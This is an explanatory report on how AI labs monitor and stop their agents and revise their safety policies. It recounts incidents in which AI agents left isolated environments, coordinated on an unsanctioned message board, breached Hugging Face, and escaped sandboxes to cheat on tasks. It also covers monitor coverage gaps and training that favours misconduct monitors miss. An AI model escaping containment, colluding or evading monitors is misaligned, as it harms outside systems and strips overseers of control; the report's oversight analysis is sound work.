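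OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the October system as a series of layers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, lightweight classifiers first check a model's internal activity for worrying patterns. If they flag an agent, a reviewing model reads the agent's recent work, and if that review also raises concerns, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. The most important training runs and all internal coding skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model, which checks them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

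The classifiers might miss new kinds of misconduct, so OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Each case found in this sample suggests about twenty in all the unflagged activity, provided that the reviewing model can recognise that kind of misconduct.

OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report, notes that the company ran this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

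The replay may also have tested the October system partly on material that had helped to build it. In August, OpenAI wrote that it had used what it learned from its investigation to make its monitor better at recognising the types of behaviour in the incident, and those improvements may have gone into the October system. The replay also tested only the alert. The responders of 27 June had an alert two weeks before the intrusion, so another 30 hours of warning would have helped only if the people who received the alert had acted differently.

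A real incident in September is better evidence because it involved people responding to an alert. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its leading models while it strengthened the containment. In July, agents had been reaching the internet for 11 days before an alert finally led OpenAI to them. The September incident was a single case, though, and OpenAI had every reason to be looking for that kind of incident. The figures again come from the company itself.

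### Stopping a run in 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central service for stopping agents, which can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job has an identifier, which the system checks before the model produces anything. If the job has lost its authorisation, it gets no more output. Every research job that involves agents must also have an approved safety case.

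This partly addresses the October incidents. The check runs where the model's output is generated, not in each project's code, which researchers and their agents constantly change. An agent that misreads its instructions can still alter a project, but it should find it much harder to prevent a stop order from halting the work. If the service fails, it blocks all requests, so the research stops instead of continuing unsupervised. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this arrangement already applied to the most advanced models and would reach the rest within days.

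However, the 35 seconds are a small part of the total delay. In August, OpenAI aimed to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying, and responders then had another 30 minutes to decide. A response that met both targets could still take an hour before the 35 seconds began. The process can be faster, as in September, when a breach reached human review in 18 minutes.

The monitor can now also send a stop order by itself, without waiting for a person to act. Every false alarm may therefore interrupt an experiment, which will give researchers a reason to ask for a higher threshold. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without these figures, it is hard to tell how much pressure there is likely to be to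 raise the threshold.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff also track the monitor's flags during reinforcement learning and consider them when deciding whether to continue or modify a run. Acting on a rising number of flags makes sense, but flags are only a proxy for misconduct. A company that kept preferring the runs with the fewest flags might end up selecting models whose misconduct its monitor can't detect.

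Some critics doubt that monitoring can fulfil this duty for long. In July, OpenAI had also disclosed that it stopped using an internal model built to work unaided for long periods after it misbehaved, and that it introduced new safeguards. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi praised the company for the decision and for disclosing it, but rejected continually catching agents' escape attempts as a medium- or long-term solution. On this view, a company that patches one problem after another leaves the underlying cause unaddressed while its models improve.

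Later events give this argument some support, since October's failures came after August's reforms and exposed a weakness the reforms had not covered. But the argument is against relying on monitoring alone, and thezvi accepts monitoring as one layer of defence. OpenAI says it is also changing its training. In September, the monitor gave the company a chance to intervene while a misbehaving model was running. Better training would have made that unnecessary only if it had already worked by then.

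### What outsiders have confirmed

Most of the evidence so far comes from OpenAI. The main independent account of the July incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which reports on six days the three spent at OpenAI. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where marked in the text.

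The findings confirm that the agents acted together and on a large scale. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board. FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reproduces a summary of the findings, reports more than 70,000 messages and files and states that 700 agents went on to take part in the attack.

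The investigators set out to understand the agents, and their report does not verify OpenAI's account of which employees knew what. The version on Redwood's site gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings gives 7 to 13 July, which it describes as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Both periods exclude the warning signs of late May. The report also does not confirm OpenAI's claim that the newer monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the breach.

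In a separate exercise, Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed up to 21 July and found weaknesses in it, which they report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. They estimated that the system covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). OpenAI has told METR that it has since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this or established how much the expanded system covers.

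The estimate of 75% to 94% and the 99.9% that OpenAI had claimed in March could both be right, because OpenAI was counting only coding traffic, while the outside researchers were counting everything that agents did. If coding made up four-fifths of the total and nothing else had a monitor, 99.9% of coding would come to about 80% of the whole. If the outside estimate is right, 6% to 25% of all agent activity had no monitor, which is 60 to 250 times the 0.1% in OpenAI's figure. Laboratories that promise a level of coverage therefore need to specify which activity they are counting.

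In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, another assessor, will test the claims that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

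The terms limit what the assessors can find out and publish. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo's agreement also prevents it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

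Assessors can study a model's behaviour from transcripts and tests, so those limits matter less for questions about behaviour. They matter a lot for the failures of May and June, when people had seen what the agents were doing but those who could have stopped the agents either did not hear about it or were not persuaded. The evidence for such failures is mostly in what employees wrote and said to one another.

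Other companies have had similar trouble with their agents. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has described agents escaping from isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These reports are a poor basis for ranking the companies' monitoring, because a company that watches its agents more closely will find more to disclose. METR wants every developer to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally through independent researchers. A common log would make comparison easier only if each company also published how much of its agents' activity it monitored.

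## When the written requirement is changed

Between March and October 2026, OpenAI revised its monitoring rules twice, and both times it asked more of its staff. A developer can also weaken a requirement. Smoke alarm makers could not rewrite the hamburger test in UL 217 on their own to avoid it. An AI company, however, writes its own frontier safety framework, decides whether its models have reached the thresholds in it, and can change the text if it doesn't like the consequences.

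### Rules for show and rules that become law

In "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977), the American sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them to. Following those rules closely would often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the rules and lets staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. Uber's ban on phones fits fairly well, since supervisors rarely checked whether staff followed it. Decoupling differs from drift in that staff may never have followed the rule, rather than gradually moving away from it.

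Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second kind of decoupling in "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk" (2012), in which an organisation follows a rule but the rule does little to serve its own purpose. They expected this to become more common as outsiders demanded more proof of compliance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it every year with safeguards that don't work.

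Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, studied what employers did after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without spelling out how to comply. Many set up grievance procedures. Personnel managers claimed, with little evidence at first, that these would protect employers in court. In "The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation" (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger found that the claim became true as judges began to accept it. Edelman calls this legal endogeneity, meaning that a law gets part of its content from the organisations it regulates. Her work explains how companies' readings of a law reach the courts and affect everyone else, while Bamberger's engineers fixed a law's meaning only inside one company's software.

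Decoupling and legal endogeneity require different evidence. An investigator finds decoupling by comparing a rule with what people do. That comparison could miss legal endogeneity, because practice may match the rule once the rule has come to mean whatever organisations were already doing. To find legal endogeneity, the investigator would have to trace how courts and regulators read the rule over the years.

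Neither account quite predicts that a company will rewrite its promises in public. A company that wanted only to look safe would do better to keep an impressive promise and ignore it. But revising a promise can also close a gap between rule and practice by relaxing the rule. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted in its public log of the policy that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. That is a sensible reason, and three days hardly matter, but the company still relaxed a requirement it had failed to meet.

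### A footnote about insiders

Anthropic's policy used to sort safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 31 March 2025, this standard had to cover "most insider risk", excluding only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, required controls only against "basic insider risk", meaning the risk from people without access to the systems that process model weights. Employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, now count as "sophisticated" whatever their skill, and fall outside the standard. The main text still lists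 internal employees among the groups the standard covers, so the change is visible only in footnote 11.

In its log, Anthropic calls this "a minor revision". The entry correctly notes that the standard now excludes sophisticated insiders, but it omits the definition that makes the exclusion so broad. Eight days after the revision took effect, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a model for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

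The policy's changelog gives Anthropic's reasons. ASL-3 was meant partly for models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons, such as biological weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and said few employees could steal the weights anyway. The policy also required ASL-3 security for models that could automate an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic expected the main danger from these models to be AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't depend on theft.

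The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a single thief who published the weights would give everybody an unguarded model. If theft hardly matters to the danger from automated research, as the second argument holds, it is hard to see why the policy required security against theft to address that danger. A better defence is that researchers need access to the models they work on, so protecting the weights from them is much harder than keeping criminals out, and that an intermediate standard can require keeping criminals out without also requiring protection from researchers.

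Critics found the timing suspicious. They thought Anthropic might have been unable to meet the old standard, and complained that outsiders had to take its compliance on trust. Anthropic says it acted early. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing the protections before any model needed them, and its *Activating ASL3 protections* describes the launch as a proactive decision to use a higher standard than the company was sure it needed. However, the policy required Anthropic to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, so the caution was partly required.

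If Anthropic was not ready, it could have used interim measures. Both versions of the policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve such measures if they gave the same level of assurance. The two had to share the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy. This would have kept the old standard in place and left a record of the shortfall, but Anthropic rewrote the footnote instead, so it had no shortfall to record.

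Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise in much the same way. In 2023, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. As *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out, the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not define it. Anthropic had given up a version of that commitment on 31 March, 52 days before the launch, because it thought the commitment added needless complexity. The changelog inside the policy mentions this, but the summary in the public log doesn't. The policy did describe the more dangerous abilities that would call for ASL-4, so Anthropic could test for them without having settled the safeguards. That made the loss smaller, but the promise was meant to ensure that the next set of safeguards was worked out before anyone needed them.

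### The end of the pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. For example, protection against theft by the most capable states has moved from the company's requirements to its recommendations.

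Anthropic announced the change in a long post on the day it took effect, and gave three reasons for it (Anthropic, 2026). First, its tests could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high either. Second, governments had done less than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic added that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

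The policy also argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This justifies continuing only if a pause would do more harm by letting less careful companies get ahead than it would prevent by keeping one dangerous model out of use. That could well be true of a small risk that rivals are already creating. It is much less convincing for a model that is ahead of everyone else's, and Anthropic accepts this. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one and if Anthropic cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. But such evidence will be hard to get, because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret.

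Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. He also pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. One reader replied in the LessWrong discussion that employees had talked about revising it as they learned more, never about following it only if other companies did the same, and called the change "massive". thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when it would be dangerous.

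The summary at the front of version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP was unconditional, but footnote 17 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the original 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", and that the second version broadened the exception. The commitment had therefore been conditional since October 2024, but Anthropic can't really blame readers for missing such a large condition in a footnote.

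Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the new version but later changed their minds. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. The third option was to drop the promise, explain why, and publish more. They prefer this one because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody will follow.

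This is a good argument against decoupling, and it counts in Anthropic's favour that it gave up a promise that had earned it a lot of credit. The company also added duties, and now publishes a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. But honesty about a weaker promise doesn't replace what the stronger one did. Williams and Freund note that a pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will not get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

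Williams and Freund's comparison was useful partly because Anthropic's log provides a marked-up copy of the changes for version 2.2 and for the smaller updates after 3.0, but not for 3.0 itself. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might well have been unreadable, but without one, readers had to find the smaller changes themselves. Williams and Freund found that the new policy had dropped radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, without explaining why.

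### Defining automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble with the threshold for AI systems that take over AI research. Under version 2.2, a model reached the first such threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic then had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk from models pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level.

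On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. The new threshold was the ability to compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one year, which had previously defined the next threshold up.

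Anthropic acted despite the difficulty. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the policy did not require one. Version 3.0 also added a category for models with the access and ability to carry out serious sabotage, whether or not they can do a researcher's whole job. For these models, Anthropic promises to describe the risk and its monitoring. It expects to be able to make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage, but does not guarantee this.

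Anthropic rewrote the new threshold twice in the next five months. In April, it described the first rewrite in its log as a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but wrote in the policy's own changelog that there were "some substantive changes". Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model reaches the threshold if either Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase.

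The July changelog explains what this leaves out. Suppose progress would have halved this year because computing power ran short, but AI tools doubled it again. The overall pace is unchanged, so the second test is not met, even though the tools are responsible for half the progress. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a steady pace doesn't suggest. This is coherent, and the company admits the idea has been difficult to put into a workable form. But the same threshold determines when Anthropic must have outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report and when its promises to delay a model apply, so each time the company narrows the definition, those duties apply in fewer cases.

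The revisions have not consistently made the requirements stricter or looser. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to call for an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and it is hard to tell whether the new version is stricter or looser overall, even with both texts side by side. The old threshold concerned weapons far more damaging than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons about as damaging, which is stricter. But a model used to reach the threshold by giving expert teams significant help, and it must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is looser.

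### Clauses about rivals

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on other companies. In April 2025, it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework and announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it did so, it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

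Critics took the clause as permission to follow the least careful company. The conditions make that harder, especially the public acknowledgement, because everyone would know that a standard had fallen. The last condition is less reassuring, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, almost any safeguards will be more protective. OpenAI's reason is similar to Anthropic's, that its restraint achieves less if a comparable system is already available elsewhere.

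Google DeepMind had gone further in February 2025. The second version of its Frontier Safety Framework made the policy more specific by recommending security levels for its various capability thresholds. But the company described these safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It argued that one company's security does little for society if thieves can get an equivalent model from another. A critic could reply that every developer might then wait for the others. Its announcement concentrated on the new recommendations and procedures. Google DeepMind strengthened the framework that September by extending its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments.

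### Telling a correction from an excuse

The case for revising these policies is strong. In 2023, Anthropic was writing rules for models that nobody had built, and some of its guesses were bound to be wrong. A company that may never change its rules will either follow bad ones or start ignoring them, which is how decoupling begins. The case against revision is that a company changing a threshold as its models approach it is setting its own standard after seeing some of the results. It can do this in good faith, since the people who find a requirement burdensome are also the most likely to notice what is wrong with it.

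Four things help tell the two apart: when the change was made, whether the reason for it would have been just as good a year earlier, who approved it, and whether the company would have met the old requirement.

| Revision | When it came | Main reason given | Would the company have met the old text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: longer interval between evaluations | After a missed deadline | Frequent tests were less thorough | No, by three days |
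| Anthropic, May 2025: fewer insiders covered | Eight days before the launch under ASL-3 | Insiders add little to the risks concerned | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic, February 2026: entry-level researcher threshold removed | Two weeks after reporting that it was hard to rule out | Thresholds were ambiguous, and one company cannot act alone | Yes, if the company was right that its model fell short of the threshold |
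| OpenAI, August 2026: monitoring extended to evaluations | After the July incident | Monitors had not covered the evaluations | The old rule did not cover them |

Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it can mislead. Companies often discover that a standard is badly written while preparing to meet it, so honest corrections will also cluster around deadlines. Whether the reason for the change rests on new evidence matters more. Anthropic's argument about insiders did not depend on anything it had learned that spring, so it could have made the argument in version 2.1, published six weeks earlier. Its difficulty in ruling out the research threshold was new evidence, as was the July incident at OpenAI.

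Approval is a weak safeguard at Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose policy changes, and the board can approve or refuse them after consulting the Trust, which has only an advisory role in these changes. The same two people decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Under version 2.2, they also decided what the policy meant where it was unintentionally ambiguous, and aimed to clarify the text in the next update. Their interpretation could therefore become part of the policy without anyone outside the company having a say.

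In May 2025, Anthropic did not answer the most informative question about the revision, which was whether its controls already covered the insiders it was about to exclude. If they did, the revision made no practical difference and the critics were wrong. If they did not, Anthropic had avoided a breach by changing the rule. A public answer might have told a dishonest employee where the defences were weak, which is a fair reason for keeping the details secret, but it does not justify withholding the answer from an outside auditor, who could have confirmed whether the company met the old standard on the day it ended.

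### Laws on disclosing changes

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework since 1 January 2026. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish material changes. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to record how and why they changed their framework, with a version number and date. They must give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it, but the public may see only a summary.

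None of these rules existed in May 2025, when Anthropic added its footnote about insiders. California's deadline would have let Anthropic wait until 13 June to justify the footnote, three weeks after launching the model it applied to. Under the EU code, the AI Office would have had the explanation by 21 May, the day before the launch, if Anthropic had confirmed the change on the day it took effect. Anthropic's own policy is stricter than California's law on this point because it requires the company to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect.

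California's duty also applies only to material changes, and the developer is the first to judge which changes are material. Anthropic called the insider footnote minor. The law requires a justification but sets no standard for it, and no official has to approve the change.

Legal endogeneity is easier to see in how these frameworks entered the law than in any single revision. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and they describe these frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its own policy and regards this influence as a success. Judges in Edelman's cases took years to accept what employers had devised, whereas California's legislature wrote the companies' frameworks directly into the statute. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up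 to $1 million, so when it rewrites the framework, it also changes part of what the law requires of it. The law limits these changes by listing subjects that every framework must address, but it leaves most thresholds and safeguards to the developer. Future decisions will show whether courts and regulators accept a weak framework as compliance, as judges once accepted a grievance procedure.

The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the legal document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory duties and calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary. It may keep the two separate simply because the laws define catastrophic risk differently from the policy. But the separation could also let Anthropic revise the better-known policy without triggering California's duty to explain, unless the change also affects the compliance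 document. Anthropic nonetheless explained its changes to the policy in February 2026.

Outsiders therefore still do some of the checking. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, including unannounced ones. In March 2025, it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of voluntary commitments made to the Biden administration. Anthropic replied that it still stood by them. The following month, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, compared the old and new versions of the Preparedness Framework and found that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of every fine-tuned model, meaning one it had trained further for a particular use. The company's own list of changes had left this out. Adler could find the change because both versions were public, but outsiders can't check an internal instruction this way, such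 as the list of commands that an agent may run without approval.

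## What keeps a delegated requirement intact

A list of commands that an agent may run without approval can easily grow, because each addition saves somebody time and no one outside the company sees it. Refineries, airports and NASA have all had safety requirements loosen in similar ways, and between them they have found seven conditions that make this loosening harder. A randomised trial supports one condition, while others rest mainly on accident reports and engineers' judgement.

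### A named owner

If one person has to approve every change to a threshold and every exception to it, that person may notice that there have been fifty small exceptions, even though each request looks harmless. If no one is responsible for the threshold, staffing or convenience may end up determining it.

Refineries and chemical plants can follow ISA-18.2, an American standard for managing alarms. For each alarm, the plant records the set point, the likely causes, what the operator should do and what will happen if nobody does it. Anyone who wants to move the set point later has to go through a formal change procedure.

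It is hard to show that ownership alone makes anything safer. From 2016, Britain required banks to name a senior manager for each main area of responsibility, after a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped personal responsibility for failures. When the Prudential Regulation Authority reviewed the scheme in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said it had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they may have been reluctant to criticise the scheme to their own regulator.

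Naming an owner takes little effort, though it can cause delays when the owner is away. It doesn't help much if the owner lacks the time or knowledge for the job, like the head of operations at Uber who looked after safety as an extra duty.

### Bypasses that expire

Operators sometimes have good reasons to silence an alarm, so ISA-18.2 permits temporary silencing, which it calls "shelving", and regulates it. Details vary between plants, but site rules typically specify which alarms an operator may shelve alone, which need a supervisor's approval and which nobody may shelve. To shelve an alarm, the operator selects it and enters a reason. The system then starts a timer, often for no longer than a shift, records who shelved the alarm, and adds it to a list visible to everyone in the control room. At the end of the shift, the outgoing and incoming operators review this list together. When the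 time runs out, the alarm returns automatically, and anyone who still wants it quiet has to shelve it again.

Repairing an alarm may take weeks, so staff take it out of service until it is fixed. This requires authorisation and, for important alarms, another way to watch for the hazard. Under IEC 61511, an international standard for systems that shut down a process automatically, a plant may keep running with such a system bypassed only if a hazard analysis shows that temporary measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must also authorise and log the bypass and set a time limit for it.

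Expiry dates stop a temporary fix from becoming permanent without anyone noticing. Staff at Buncefield kept using a sticking gauge for over three months. If they had needed to renew an exception every 12-hour shift, they would have faced about 180 decisions, and somebody might well have ordered a new gauge instead. But renewal can become a habit, so managers need to know the age of the exceptions as well as their number.

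A bypass should also apply only in the situations that require it. On Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, the fire pumps could start automatically, but staff switched them to manual while divers were in the water because the intakes might suck a diver in. An audit had recommended doing this only when divers were working near the intakes, but staff kept doing it for all dives. After an explosion on 6 July 1988, nobody managed to reach the pumps to start them, and 167 people died. Many other things went wrong that night, so it is uncertain how many lives the pumps would have saved.

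These procedures take up operators' time and work badly if there are too many alarms. EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, suggests that an operator can cope with about one alarm every ten minutes over the long run. Two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994. A plant that introduces shelving without reducing the number of alarms will probably end up with a very long list of shelved ones.

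### Planted cases

Airports use threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. It tells screeners afterwards that the threat was only a picture, and whether they caught it. This lets the airport measure how often screeners detect threats that most of them will rarely or never meet, and notice a decline in detection even if no real bomb arrives.

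Planted cases may also keep people alert. In a 2005 paper in *Nature*, the American psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reported that volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find more of them once targets became rare again. The practice worked by making people readier to report a target, which also means more false alarms.

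An announced test can overstate normal performance. In a 2013 study, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into radiologists' ordinary work. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Radiologists who read the same images in a test session where cancer was common missed 12%.

A planted case tests only the part of the system it passes through. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover US government testers got mock weapons and explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers carried the items on their bodies, and inserting a test picture into an image of a bag doesn't test whether screeners would find items carried that way.

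An AI company could stage a sabotage attempt every week. If its monitor and reviewers caught all 52 in a year, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That is imprecise, but the company would learn much more than from one real attempt every two years. The main burdens are reviewers' time and the work of making the attempts realistic.

### New tests after a change

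A test result applies to a monitor together with the system it was watching at the time. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its launch on 4 June 1996. Its navigation units ran software from Ariane 4 that shut a unit down after an unexpected error. This made sense for a hardware fault, because a backup unit could take over. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so a calculation produced a number too large for the software to store. The active unit shut down, and the backup, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a moment earlier.

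The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path. Engineers had relied partly on the units' success in Ariane 4.

Full retesting is expensive for a developer that changes its models often. The developer could instead rerun a fixed set of planted cases after each change, and do a full evaluation only if the results differ. This would catch some problems, but Ariane 5's navigation units would presumably have passed every test written for Ariane 4. Somebody also has to work out what the new system does that the old one did not, and write tests for that.

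### Stopping when nobody can explain the alarm

On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a review normally required proof that it was safe. They had too little data on cold launches to prove either, which under the normal requirement would have kept the shuttle on the ground.

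OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof back where Boisjoly thought it belonged. Such a default protects a requirement when people are under pressure and the evidence is unclear, which is when they are most likely to reinterpret it. The Challenger case is persuasive, but it was chosen because it ended badly, and managers must have approved many other launches despite somebody's doubts.

Stopping a run after an alert loses time, and if false alarms are common, staff will be strongly tempted to explain alerts away. If they can keep a run going only by calling an alert false, they may get quick at finding reasons to do so. Stopping also has to be safe. A factory press can stop at any moment, but an aircraft in flight can't, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

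### Independence from the schedule

The investigators of the Columbia accident recommended a technical authority at NASA that would own the technical requirements and decide on all waivers. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. In the system NASA eventually adopted, engineering, safety and medical officers answer to people outside the project they review. A project manager needs these officers' agreement to depart from a requirement the officers own. Disagreements can go up to NASA's administrator.

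In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both declined to approve a shuttle launch because foam might break off from part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, arguing that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, but that is little evidence that the decision was right. The technical authority could not prevent the launch, but the objection reached the top of the agency, and Griffin accepted the risk openly. Before Challenger, by contrast, NASA's most senior managers never heard about Thiokol's advice.

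Stronger evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned some factories to a different system, in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers chose who audited which factory, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. According to their 2013 paper, auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment and how much from the repeated measurements.

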